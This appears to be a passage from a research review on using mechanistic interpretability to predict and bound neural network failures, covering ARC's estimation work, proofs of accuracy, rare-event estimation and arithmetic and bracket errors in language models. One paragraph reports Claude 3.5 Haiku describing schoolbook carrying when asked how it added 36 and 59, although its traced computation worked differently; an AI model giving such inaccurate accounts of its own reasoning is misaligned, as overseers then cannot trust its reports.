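Huang and colleagues changed features of the questions that should not affect the answer, such as the currency format or the language of the names. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, then tested how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for some of their ten tests and compares counterfactual simulation with the best score based on the model's confidence:

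| Task | Change | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a price is in a range | Different currency format | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name the person who receives an object | Names from another language | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Recall facts | Different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Follow an instruction | Longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten tests and improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. On a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the causal methods had no clear advantage over confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little more than a multiple-choice format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them.

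Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer when patched but were poor predictors of errors. The model probably computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right, so a causal account can predict failures only if it also includes the step that fails.

These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who predicted which rule a network had learned by comparing it with other networks. A by-product of learning to nest can be a good clue to the rule even if it doesn't help the network produce its answers. Huang and colleagues instead predicted which of a single model's answers would be wrong, and the steps that produce an answer are far more informative about that. Counterfactual simulation has to be run on each new question, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't identify in advance which kinds of question the model will get wrong.

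Results are more modest for harder tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict whether a model that solved an olympiad problem would also solve altered versions of it. Its two initial predictors scored 58% and 69% against 50% for guessing, and the lower score is uncertain enough that it may be no better than chance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted the effect of prompt changes no better than agents that only read the transcript.

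### When an explanation extends to new inputs

The bracket networks also show how an explanation can be accurate on every familiar input and still leave the new ones undecided. Suppose a network computes whether the counts are equal and whether the depth ever falls below 0, and a final step turns these two signals into an answer. That step meets only three of the four possible combinations in training:

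| Counts equal? | Depth ever below 0? | Occurs in training? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Accept |
| No | No | Yes | Reject |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Yes | Yes | Never | Reject |

"Accept if the counts are equal" and "accept if the counts are equal and the depth never falls below 0" describe the network's final step equally well on familiar strings. Measuring the network's accuracy on those strings can't distinguish the two descriptions, because none of the strings produces the fourth row.

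An explanation extends to a new kind of input when each of its steps holds for all the values that step will receive on those inputs. Researchers have to establish this separately from the explanation's accuracy on the sample, and they can sometimes derive it from the weights. The formula for ARC's ten-weight network covers every pair of numbers, so it predicts an error on 1,000 followed by 1,000.3, although training almost never includes numbers that large. Wen and colleagues' balance condition is a similar argument for strings of any length.

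The explanation of the one-layer adder covers every five-digit question, including those with rare cascades of carries. It does not cover longer numbers, whose digits occupy positions the network never trained on. Other addition networks failed on longer sums even when no carrying was needed.

Where researchers cannot derive the result, they can test each step on generated values from the wider range, such as depths of 11 and 12 in Friedman's networks. For the final step of a bracket checker, patching could supply the missing combination of equal counts and a below-zero signal without any unfamiliar string. An experimenter would take a properly nested string and copy in only the below-zero signal from a familiar string that has one. If the network then rejects the string, its final step probably uses the signal even when the counts are equal. Causal scrubbing would make the same swap to test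 the description that mentions only the counts, because that description treats the signal as irrelevant. The description's score would fall if the network uses the signal. Both tests require isolating the signal from the count, since copying both would make the network reject the string under either rule.

Even if every step listed in an explanation passed its test, the tests would miss the problem in the first-symbol networks, where something inactive on familiar strings seems to take over on others. For an explanation to cover new inputs, researchers must also show that the components it leaves out stay irrelevant on those inputs. In a small network, they can check this by ablating those components together on strings generated from the wider range. Familiar strings can't be used for this check because the leftover circuit has no visible effect on them.

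## Can an explanation say how often a network will fail?

The pseudocode for the one-layer adder implies an error rate of 1.35% on random sums, and the measured rate is about 1.26%. An explanation can therefore predict a failure rate fairly well when failures are common enough to count. The prediction is more useful when failures are rare, because counting them then requires testing a very large number of inputs.

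### What random tests can establish

Suppose a network fails on a share *p* of inputs. The chance that *N* independent random tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*N*. So if none of the *N* tests fail, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. After a million sums with no errors, one can claim a rate below about 3 in a million, and claiming a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion error-free tests. One failure among the *N* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*N*.

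Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. The relative uncertainty is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so measuring a rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures. At one failure per billion inputs, that means about 100 billion tests.

Tiny networks run fast enough to make some of this testing feasible, but the compute required grows with the network, and the bound holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. About 4.5 in 10 billion random ten-digit sums have a carry that starts in the ones column and passes through all nine others. A tester would need about 6.7 billion random sums for a 95% chance of including even one.

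### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Each has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. There are only 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run each model on all of them and find its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

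In these networks, the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so in the sequence 20, 30, 50, 40 nearly all the attention goes to 50. The largest number is harder to pick out when others are close to it. With one 50 and three 49s, the 50 would get only about 53% of the attention. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which Gross and colleagues put at about 0.012% of sequences.

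Each of their proofs combines a program that calculates a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The longest proof runs the network on every sequence. A much shorter one is possible because the head's output is a weighted average of what it reads. The sequence 20, 30, 50, 40 therefore behaves like a mixture of simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 20, 20, 50, 40 and 30, 30, 50, 40. If the network is right on the simpler sequences by a suitable test, it must be right on the mixture. The program only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one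 other, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000.

Shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one worst case, and some replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. Wherever the explanation has a gap, the program assumes the most damaging value the missing part could take, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing fills the same gaps with random values, so it can miss a rare input.

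| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Failure rate it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Small numbers treated together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| The same, without a regrouping step | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 65.1% |

The regrouping step shows how an explanation can tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a network's margin is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number. The first term is 10 when the number is small and 0 when it is large, and the second is the reverse. The sum is always 10, but a program that takes the worst case of each term separately gets 0, because it treats the number as both large and small at once. If researchers know that the second term depends mainly on this number, they can move that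 term's average at each value of the number into the first term before taking the worst case. This removes most of the gap between the bound and the true margin.

Gross and colleagues found that the bound also depends on how accurate the explanation is. For proofs of a given length, the bound was tighter when a network's attention scores were closer to a single pattern, though a linear fit explained only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since a tight bound indicates accuracy and a short proof indicates simplicity. It lists two later applications of the method, including one to networks that learn group operations such as modular addition.

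The guarantees are still far too loose for rare failures. The 95.3% proof allows a failure rate almost 60 times the real one, because every sequence it leaves unsettled counts as a failure. Random testing gives a comparable figure with very little computation, since 63 successes in a row support an accuracy above 95.3% with 95% confidence. Unlike random testing, the proof gives a certain bound and narrows the search for failures to about 790,000 unsettled sequences. The task is small enough that one could run the network on all of them.

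Larger networks make the problem worse. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, each of which has a main pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. The remainders mostly don't accumulate, but a proof that handles the matrices separately has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way, so its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise fails to build up across layers. They suggest giving up certainty and looking for estimates that hold in typical cases.

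### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating such probabilities in transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or common Spanish tokens, with each token drawn independently. For each kind, they estimated how often the network gives a particular token the highest logit. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the network. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually find no input that produces the target token, so its estimate would be zero.

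They estimated the true probabilities by running each network on about 4.3 billion inputs. The rarest targets would appear only about four times in that sample, so the estimates for those targets could easily be off by half.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to produce the rare output more often than they would normally occur, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose one token triggers the output and appears in one input in a million. A researcher could draw inputs in which it appears half the time and count each hit as two millionths of a hit, which gives close to the right average after a handful of runs. The simpler method adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using the network's gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that trigger the output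 only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from the network's activations on ordinary inputs. The better one records the final activations and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are independent, any first part could occur with any second part, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target's logit is the highest only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. The real samples will contain six or seven unusual examples of each part, but almost certainly none where both are unusual. Recombining the parts produces about 43 artificial samples where both are, which gives the right estimate of one in 100 million. The last method is a baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

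Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a penalty based on the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one. An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid overlooking a danger. Both importance sampling methods beat the recombining method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving every target the same number, which is how they represented ordinary sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, adjusting tokens separately worked better in smaller networks and the random walk worked better in larger ones, perhaps because larger networks depend more on combinations of tokens.

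These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to targets whose true probabilities they already knew. To make the same adjustment for a failure whose rate is unknown, someone would need a set of comparable failures with known rates.

Importance sampling also has to find an input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a given string is infeasible, yet the probability of that string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. They therefore remain interested in extrapolation, although it did worse than importance sampling.

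*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how both approaches become inaccurate on the rarest targets. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. For example, if unusual values of the two parts never occur on the same input, recombining them creates activations that the network never produces. The paper instead splits the rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance that is easy to measure.

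These experiments covered only single output tokens, which a developer could filter out if unwanted. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the worrying failures would involve long outputs or whole plans. The experiments also used artificial input distributions, because importance sampling requires the exact probability of each input.

### An estimate as an explanation

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its loss, or in practice its accuracy, by deduction from its structure. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. A very crude estimate, such as 10% accuracy for a network that chooses among ten answers, uses hardly any of the structure. A good one should get closer to the true accuracy as it uses more computation.

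Mechanistic estimates and sampling both become more accurate with more computation, so they can be compared by their average squared error for the same number of operations. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable "advice" about the network. The advice must be restricted, because the claim would be empty if the advice could contain the answer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, specify it as the training history, or whatever process selected the weights. Their intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

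ARC's ten-weight network meets the standard easily. A few operations on its weights give its error rate, about 1 in 13,000, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match that precision.

ARC also has a stricter test, which it calls surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits. An outcome with a probability of one half is worth one bit, and an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is worth ten. An explanation should make the network's performance unsurprising, but the explanation itself may rely on surprising facts about the weights, and these count too. For the ten-weight network, the facts are:

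| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 bits |
| Which of two coefficients is larger, in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That two coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048, in each of two regions | 22 bits |
| The accuracy, once all this is known | about 0 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

ARC considers a network fully understood if the explanation's total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. Training had to make the coefficients agree closely, because the accuracy depends on it, so 40 bits seems about right. But ARC calls the match only plausible, and has not measured the optimisation separately. Ruling out an explanation is easier, because the optimisation cannot exceed the number of bits that store the weights. An explanation with more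 surprise than that has certainly failed.

Checking every region separately works for a network this small, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used symmetries to reduce the number of checks enough to roughly match the efficiency of sampling, though it is less sure that it understands this network than the smaller one.

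### The network with 432 weights

The next network that ARC studied closely finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. It has 16 hidden entries and is right on 95.3% of random inputs. Its failures aren't rare, which ought to make its accuracy easier to estimate. Sampling also estimates it well, since 10,000 runs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

ARC worked out what five of the 16 entries do. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far. Entry 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and entry 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it, or zero. Two others, entries 6 and 7, compare the newest number with earlier ones. For the sequence 3, 9, 5 they take these values:

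| After reading | Entry 2 | Entry 4 | Entry 6 | Entry 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Entry 7 shows that the 5 is 4 below the largest number so far. Entry 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the newest, here the 9. It is zero, so only the 9 is larger than 5, and 5 must be the second largest so far. A fifth entry instead leaves out the number before the 9. Leaving out one number at a time is a good way to find the second largest, because the maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and it then falls to the second largest.

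ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden entries, covers all ten ways of leaving out a number, and is right 99% of the time. This shows that the method works, but it doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 entries. The descriptions of the five known entries are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the errors affect the answer. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to entries in the hand-built network.

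The trained network fails on 4.7% of inputs and its hand-built imitation on about 1%. So at least about 3.7 percentage points of the trained network's failures, almost four fifths of them, are on inputs that the hand-built network gets right. The hand-built network therefore lacks whatever causes those failures.

Several readers of ARC's post took up the challenge. One found that the activations of four entries closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network is always right if every number except the two largest is replaced by zero, which suggests that interference from the other eight numbers causes its failures. The same reader found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, with its angle indicating the position, and that a smaller correction indicates which of the two largest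 numbers comes first.

ARC's side asked whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The reader replied with a way to calculate the final state, given which ReLUs are active at each step. The calculation describes the method well, but it uses only the two largest numbers. The network never fails in that simplified setting, so the calculation leaves out what matters for the error rate.

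The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for a method that is as accurate as sampling on this network for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC proposed adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies. The problem was evidently still open in May 2026, when ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said that good estimates for trained networks were challenging "even for tiny models".

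### Starting from random weights

ARC's response was to start with untrained networks, then try to adapt the methods to each step of training. Wu and colleagues estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs, without running any inputs through the network. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution and tracks how the weights change it layer by layer. The description includes the average of each activation, how pairs of activations vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve.

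For a fixed number of layers, the method provably reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version started to do worse than sampling.

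Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events, by estimating how often a neuron in the last layer exceeds a high threshold. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, the method had a relative error below 30% and used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. Sampling would need about six million runs for that precision. The method continued to beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than sampling could detect.

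This is the best evidence so far that calculating from weights can measure failures too rare to observe. But it comes from networks with random weights, which contain no learned algorithm. Training selects weights that work together, and a method that treats them as random will miss the structure that an explanation describes. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the result was slightly worse than with ordinary training, and they suspect this limitation is the reason. It is also unknown whether the method can match sampling in very deep or narrow random networks.

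ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem to the public in 2026. Entrants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge wrote programs that receive the weights of a random ReLU network and predict the average activation of each neuron, within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd set the score as the average squared error in the last layer, multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum for that share so that cheap guesses couldn't win. The minimum was 0.5 in the original rules and 0.1 in Phase 1. Any method was allowed, including sampling. The networks changed between rounds:

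| Round | Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 34 billion |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in Phase 1 of the challenge tended to be variations of sampling, although the Alignment Research Center strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. One team reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that its score improved by a factor of 23 when it replaced its formulas with a refined sampler. The sampler paired each input with its negative and adjusted the samples so that their statistics matched the input distribution exactly.

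The winning refinements mostly exploited the structure of the problem, not of the particular weights. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and only the direction of the input needs sampling. jamesrahenry, a participant who surveyed the published methods, reports that several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, spread almost perfectly evenly. Other teams spent less computation on neurons that are almost always on or almost always off.

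The survey also describes one team's test of how much the standard formula method could improve. The team replaced every approximation in the method with the exact value, which it could measure on its own test networks. This version would still have placed only about fifth. So for networks of this shape, better implementation would not have been enough, and the formulas would have to track more information.

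Whether formulas or sampling does better depends on the network's width and depth, and width matters more. In a reply to the forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry compared the two methods on networks of many shapes. The depth at which sampling starts to do better rose from about 24 layers or fewer at a width of 64 to at least 48 layers at a width of 1,024. The Phase 1 networks were almost exactly at the break-even point, with an error ratio of 1.04 and an uncertainty range of 0.75 to 1.38. That comparison used fairly plain versions of both methods, and refined sampling then did better than the formulas.

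AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give formulas a better chance, but expected 16 layers to remain difficult. Formulas became competitive. On 10 September, an entry that tracked third-order cumulants and a simplified version of the fourth-order ones ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard. Public rankings were provisional because the prizes depend on a final run on networks that no entrant had seen.

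## Do such explanations carry over to large language models?

Large language models also add numbers and close brackets, so researchers can compare how large models and small networks do these tasks and how they fail. The models below date from 2019 to 2025, and their error rates do not apply to later ones.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

In 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces the model's MLP layers with parts that are easier to interpret and trained to approximate the originals. Researchers then trace which features in these parts led to the answer to a particular prompt.

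For 36+59, they found two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly. It uses a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a sum ending in 5. Together, the two calculations give 95.

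The same table entry is active in different texts. In an academic citation, for example, it helps to predict that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 plus 9, the prediction became 1998, which is good evidence that the model uses the entry. But when asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

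None of the small adders appeared to estimate the size of the sum. The language model uses such an estimate in place of a carry, so it should fail on different inputs. Suppose it picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95, but an estimate of 89 gives 85. A network that misses carries would also answer 85, but it would get 31+54 right, since that sum has no carry. A bad estimate could make that sum wrong too. The trace explains one correct answer and does not show how accurate the estimates are, so it does not give a failure rate. Anthropic says its tracing method reveals only part of what happens in the model.

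### Looking one digit ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied errors in Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. They propose that when one of these models writes a digit, it looks only one column to the right. In 147+255, the tens sum to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units produce a carry. Without the units, a model would have to guess between 3 and 4. This resembles the limit of the one-layer adder, although that network looks two columns to the right.

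They tested this on 100 sums of each of five kinds. The table gives the share with the right hundreds digit:

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100% | 100% |
| The units make a carry that stops at the tens | 236+125 | 100% | 99% |
| The tens make a carry | 252+163 | 100% | 99% |
| The tens sum to 9 and receive a carry | 246+155 | 77% | 81% |
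| The tens sum to 9 and receive no carry | 256+142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts them, but guessing would give only 50% accuracy in the last two rows. Baeumel and colleagues report that the hypothesis predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit overall, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But that prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Two random digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases, so guessing in those cases gives about 95% overall. The models mostly did better than that, so they probably use some information from the units digits.

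Llama-3 writes three digits as a single token and made almost no errors on these sums. Six-digit numbers take two tokens, and its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry from the tens caused another from the hundreds.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain such errors differently. They studied Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates a quantity they call the carry potential:

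Φ = (sum of the next column) ÷ 10 + (sum of the column after that) ÷ 100 + …

The whole-number part of Φ is the carry. For the hundreds digit of 147+255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. The model misses this carry if its estimate of Φ is slightly too low. Wen and colleagues fitted this account to the model's errors and found noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The fitted curve explains about 80% of the variation in the error rate.

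The two accounts disagree about which sums are hard. The next table applies both to the hundreds digit, using the noise level from Qwen3-4B:

| Sum | Φ | Chance of error if the model looks one digit ahead | Chance of error with a noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147+293 | 1.40 | 0% | about 0% |
| 147+255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 241+250 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 149+249 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |

On the two hard kinds of sum that Baeumel and colleagues tested, the noisy estimate would be right about 68% and 76% of the time on average. These figures are closer than 50% to the measured 71% to 86%, but they rely on a noise level taken from a different model and task. Testing sums such as 149+249 would distinguish between the accounts much better.

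Wen and colleagues also used their account to partly repair the model. They trained one probe to read the column's own sum from the activations and another to read Φ, and replaced the model's digit when it didn't fit the two readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. When they used the true carry instead of the second probe, the share was 96.0%, so the carry estimate is the repair's main weakness.

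Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) report in *Close enough?* that the account does not extend to multiplication. In small Qwen models, wrong digits in the lower columns usually had the same parity as the correct digits, whereas an error of one in the carry would have changed the parity. Errors shifted towards being off by one only in the higher columns.

Mistakes near a carry also appear in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, all models from 2025. Either the model misaligned the digits of the two numbers, or it got a close carry wrong, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10 including any carry it receives. This definition of a close carry fits both accounts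 above.

Bie and colleagues found that several models seem to have a roughly constant, independent chance of getting each close carry wrong. If that chance is 1%, a sum with 15 close carries comes out right 86% of the time. This kind of explanation predicts how likely each sum is to fail, whereas the pseudocode for the one-layer adder predicts exactly which sums fail. These results are for models working without tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer errors when it could run code, and most of the remaining errors came from not running it or from miscopying the result.

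### Reliable parts that get outvoted

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied bracket errors in seven language models, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to CodeLlama-7b and Llama2-7b (7 billion). The models had to complete a line of Python code such as `print(str(str(456` with the right number of closing brackets. Each run of one to four closing brackets is a single token, so the model has to choose between four similar tokens. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two brackets. Most did badly on three or four, and the four GPT-2 models never got four right.

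Each head and neuron adds a term to the final logits, so Rai and colleagues could check which token each one promotes. Most of the heads and neurons that did well were reliable for only one number of brackets. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate for exactly one number, and only one head was that accurate for all four. That head was right almost 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open.

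The model can therefore contain a reliable method and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a reliable head adds 2 to the logit of the right token, while ten unreliable parts each add 0.3 to the logit of the same wrong token. The wrong token then has the higher logit, 3 to 2. Doubling the head's output would put the right token ahead, 4 to 3. Rai and colleagues propose a repair based on this principle, in which they rank the parts by reliability and multiply the outputs of the most reliable ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2.

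In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening up to 60 heads did the same in every model except GPT-2 small, which still failed on four brackets. With 20 heads strengthened, scores on a general programming test changed little for CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b but rose from 11.6% to 17.1% for Llama2-7b. The method also raised Pythia-6.9b's multiplication accuracy from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong.

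The near-perfect bracket scores come from a narrow test. For each number of brackets, the prompts share one template and differ only in a three-digit number that doesn't affect the answer. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. The comparison with the whole model may also favour the head, because the head only had to rank the right token above the three other bracket tokens.

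The diagnosis is closer to that of the small bracket checkers that fell back on the first symbol, where an old circuit seems to take over on unfamiliar strings. It differs from that of the one-layer adder, which lacks a step and could not be repaired by strengthening its existing parts. Rai and colleagues could repair the models without knowing how the reliable heads count brackets, so they can't say in which kinds of code the same heads would be wrong.

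### Invented buttons on web pages

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied the same tools to a practical failure. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, as an agent that operated live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list. When looking for a used car, for example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

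A probe could partly predict these errors from the activations before the agent had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Shifting the activations along a direction taken from a similar probe, as the agent starts to name its target, corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At the measured error rate, this would cut invented actions from about 33% to 10%. If fewer than about 7.6% of actions were invented, however, applying the shift to every action would spoil more actions than it corrected.

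These results show that the model is often already heading for an invented action before it writes one, but they don't explain why. Adjusting the heads and MLP layers that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9% of the errors. Activation patching showed that the list of actions strongly influences the choice, but did not identify which property of the list causes the errors. When the researchers changed the format of the list, the probe and the correction became much less effective, so the direction they had found partly reflects the format.

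### What small networks make easier

Small networks have backup components too, but in a large model many more parts do overlapping work. For example, Pythia-6.9b has two separate sets of four heads, and strengthening either set repairs the model's bracket errors.

A short program can't compute the right next step for a web agent the way it can compute the answer to a sum or a bracket question. Aghzal and colleagues could check whether an action was on the list, but their measure doesn't count a listed action as an error when it is useless for the task.

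Finally, nobody can list the possible inputs of a web agent or describe them by a rule, as one can for five-digit sums. This also makes activation patching less effective, because it works best with two prompts that differ in a single respect, and each step of the agent has its own page, task and history. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs by deleting the action that the agent had chosen, but this produced an invented action in only 38% of cases. Explanations have carried over best for addition and brackets, which lack most of these difficulties.

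### Small models first, or large ones now?

Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism, from pragmatic interpretability, which seeks useful interventions and judges them on measurable stand-in tasks. Proponents of the two approaches disagree partly about where to start.

One argument for fully understanding small models first is that researchers can tell when an explanation of them is complete. With ARC's AlgZoo networks, for example, anyone can compare the accuracy an explanation predicts with the true accuracy. If researchers can't yet explain a network with 432 weights, they have little basis for judging how much an explanation of one with 7 billion leaves out. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the field. The work on carries gives a mild example. The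 explanation that the models look one digit ahead seemed to predict their accuracy almost exactly, but the match depended on a wrong assumption about how often digits sum to 9.

The opposing argument is that people already use large models, and that partial explanations have led to working repairs. Researchers writing on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, compare AI models to living organisms because the mechanisms of both emerge without anyone programming them. Doctors treat many diseases without fully understanding the body, and by analogy a repair can be worth making before anyone understands the whole model. Studying small networks trained on one task may also be poor preparation for studying large ones. Aghzal and colleagues argue that methods developed on narrow tasks assume a few components and positions are responsible for a behaviour, which was not true of their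 agent.

The successful repairs support the pragmatic side for common failures. GPT-2 XL got every four-bracket question wrong and the web agent invented a third of its actions, so a few hundred tests were enough to show whether a repair worked. For a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, that many tests could not show this, and the case for a complete explanation is much stronger. A partial explanation can still be useful if it predicts which inputs will fail. The noisy-estimate account predicts the failure on 149+249, although it explains only one step of addition.
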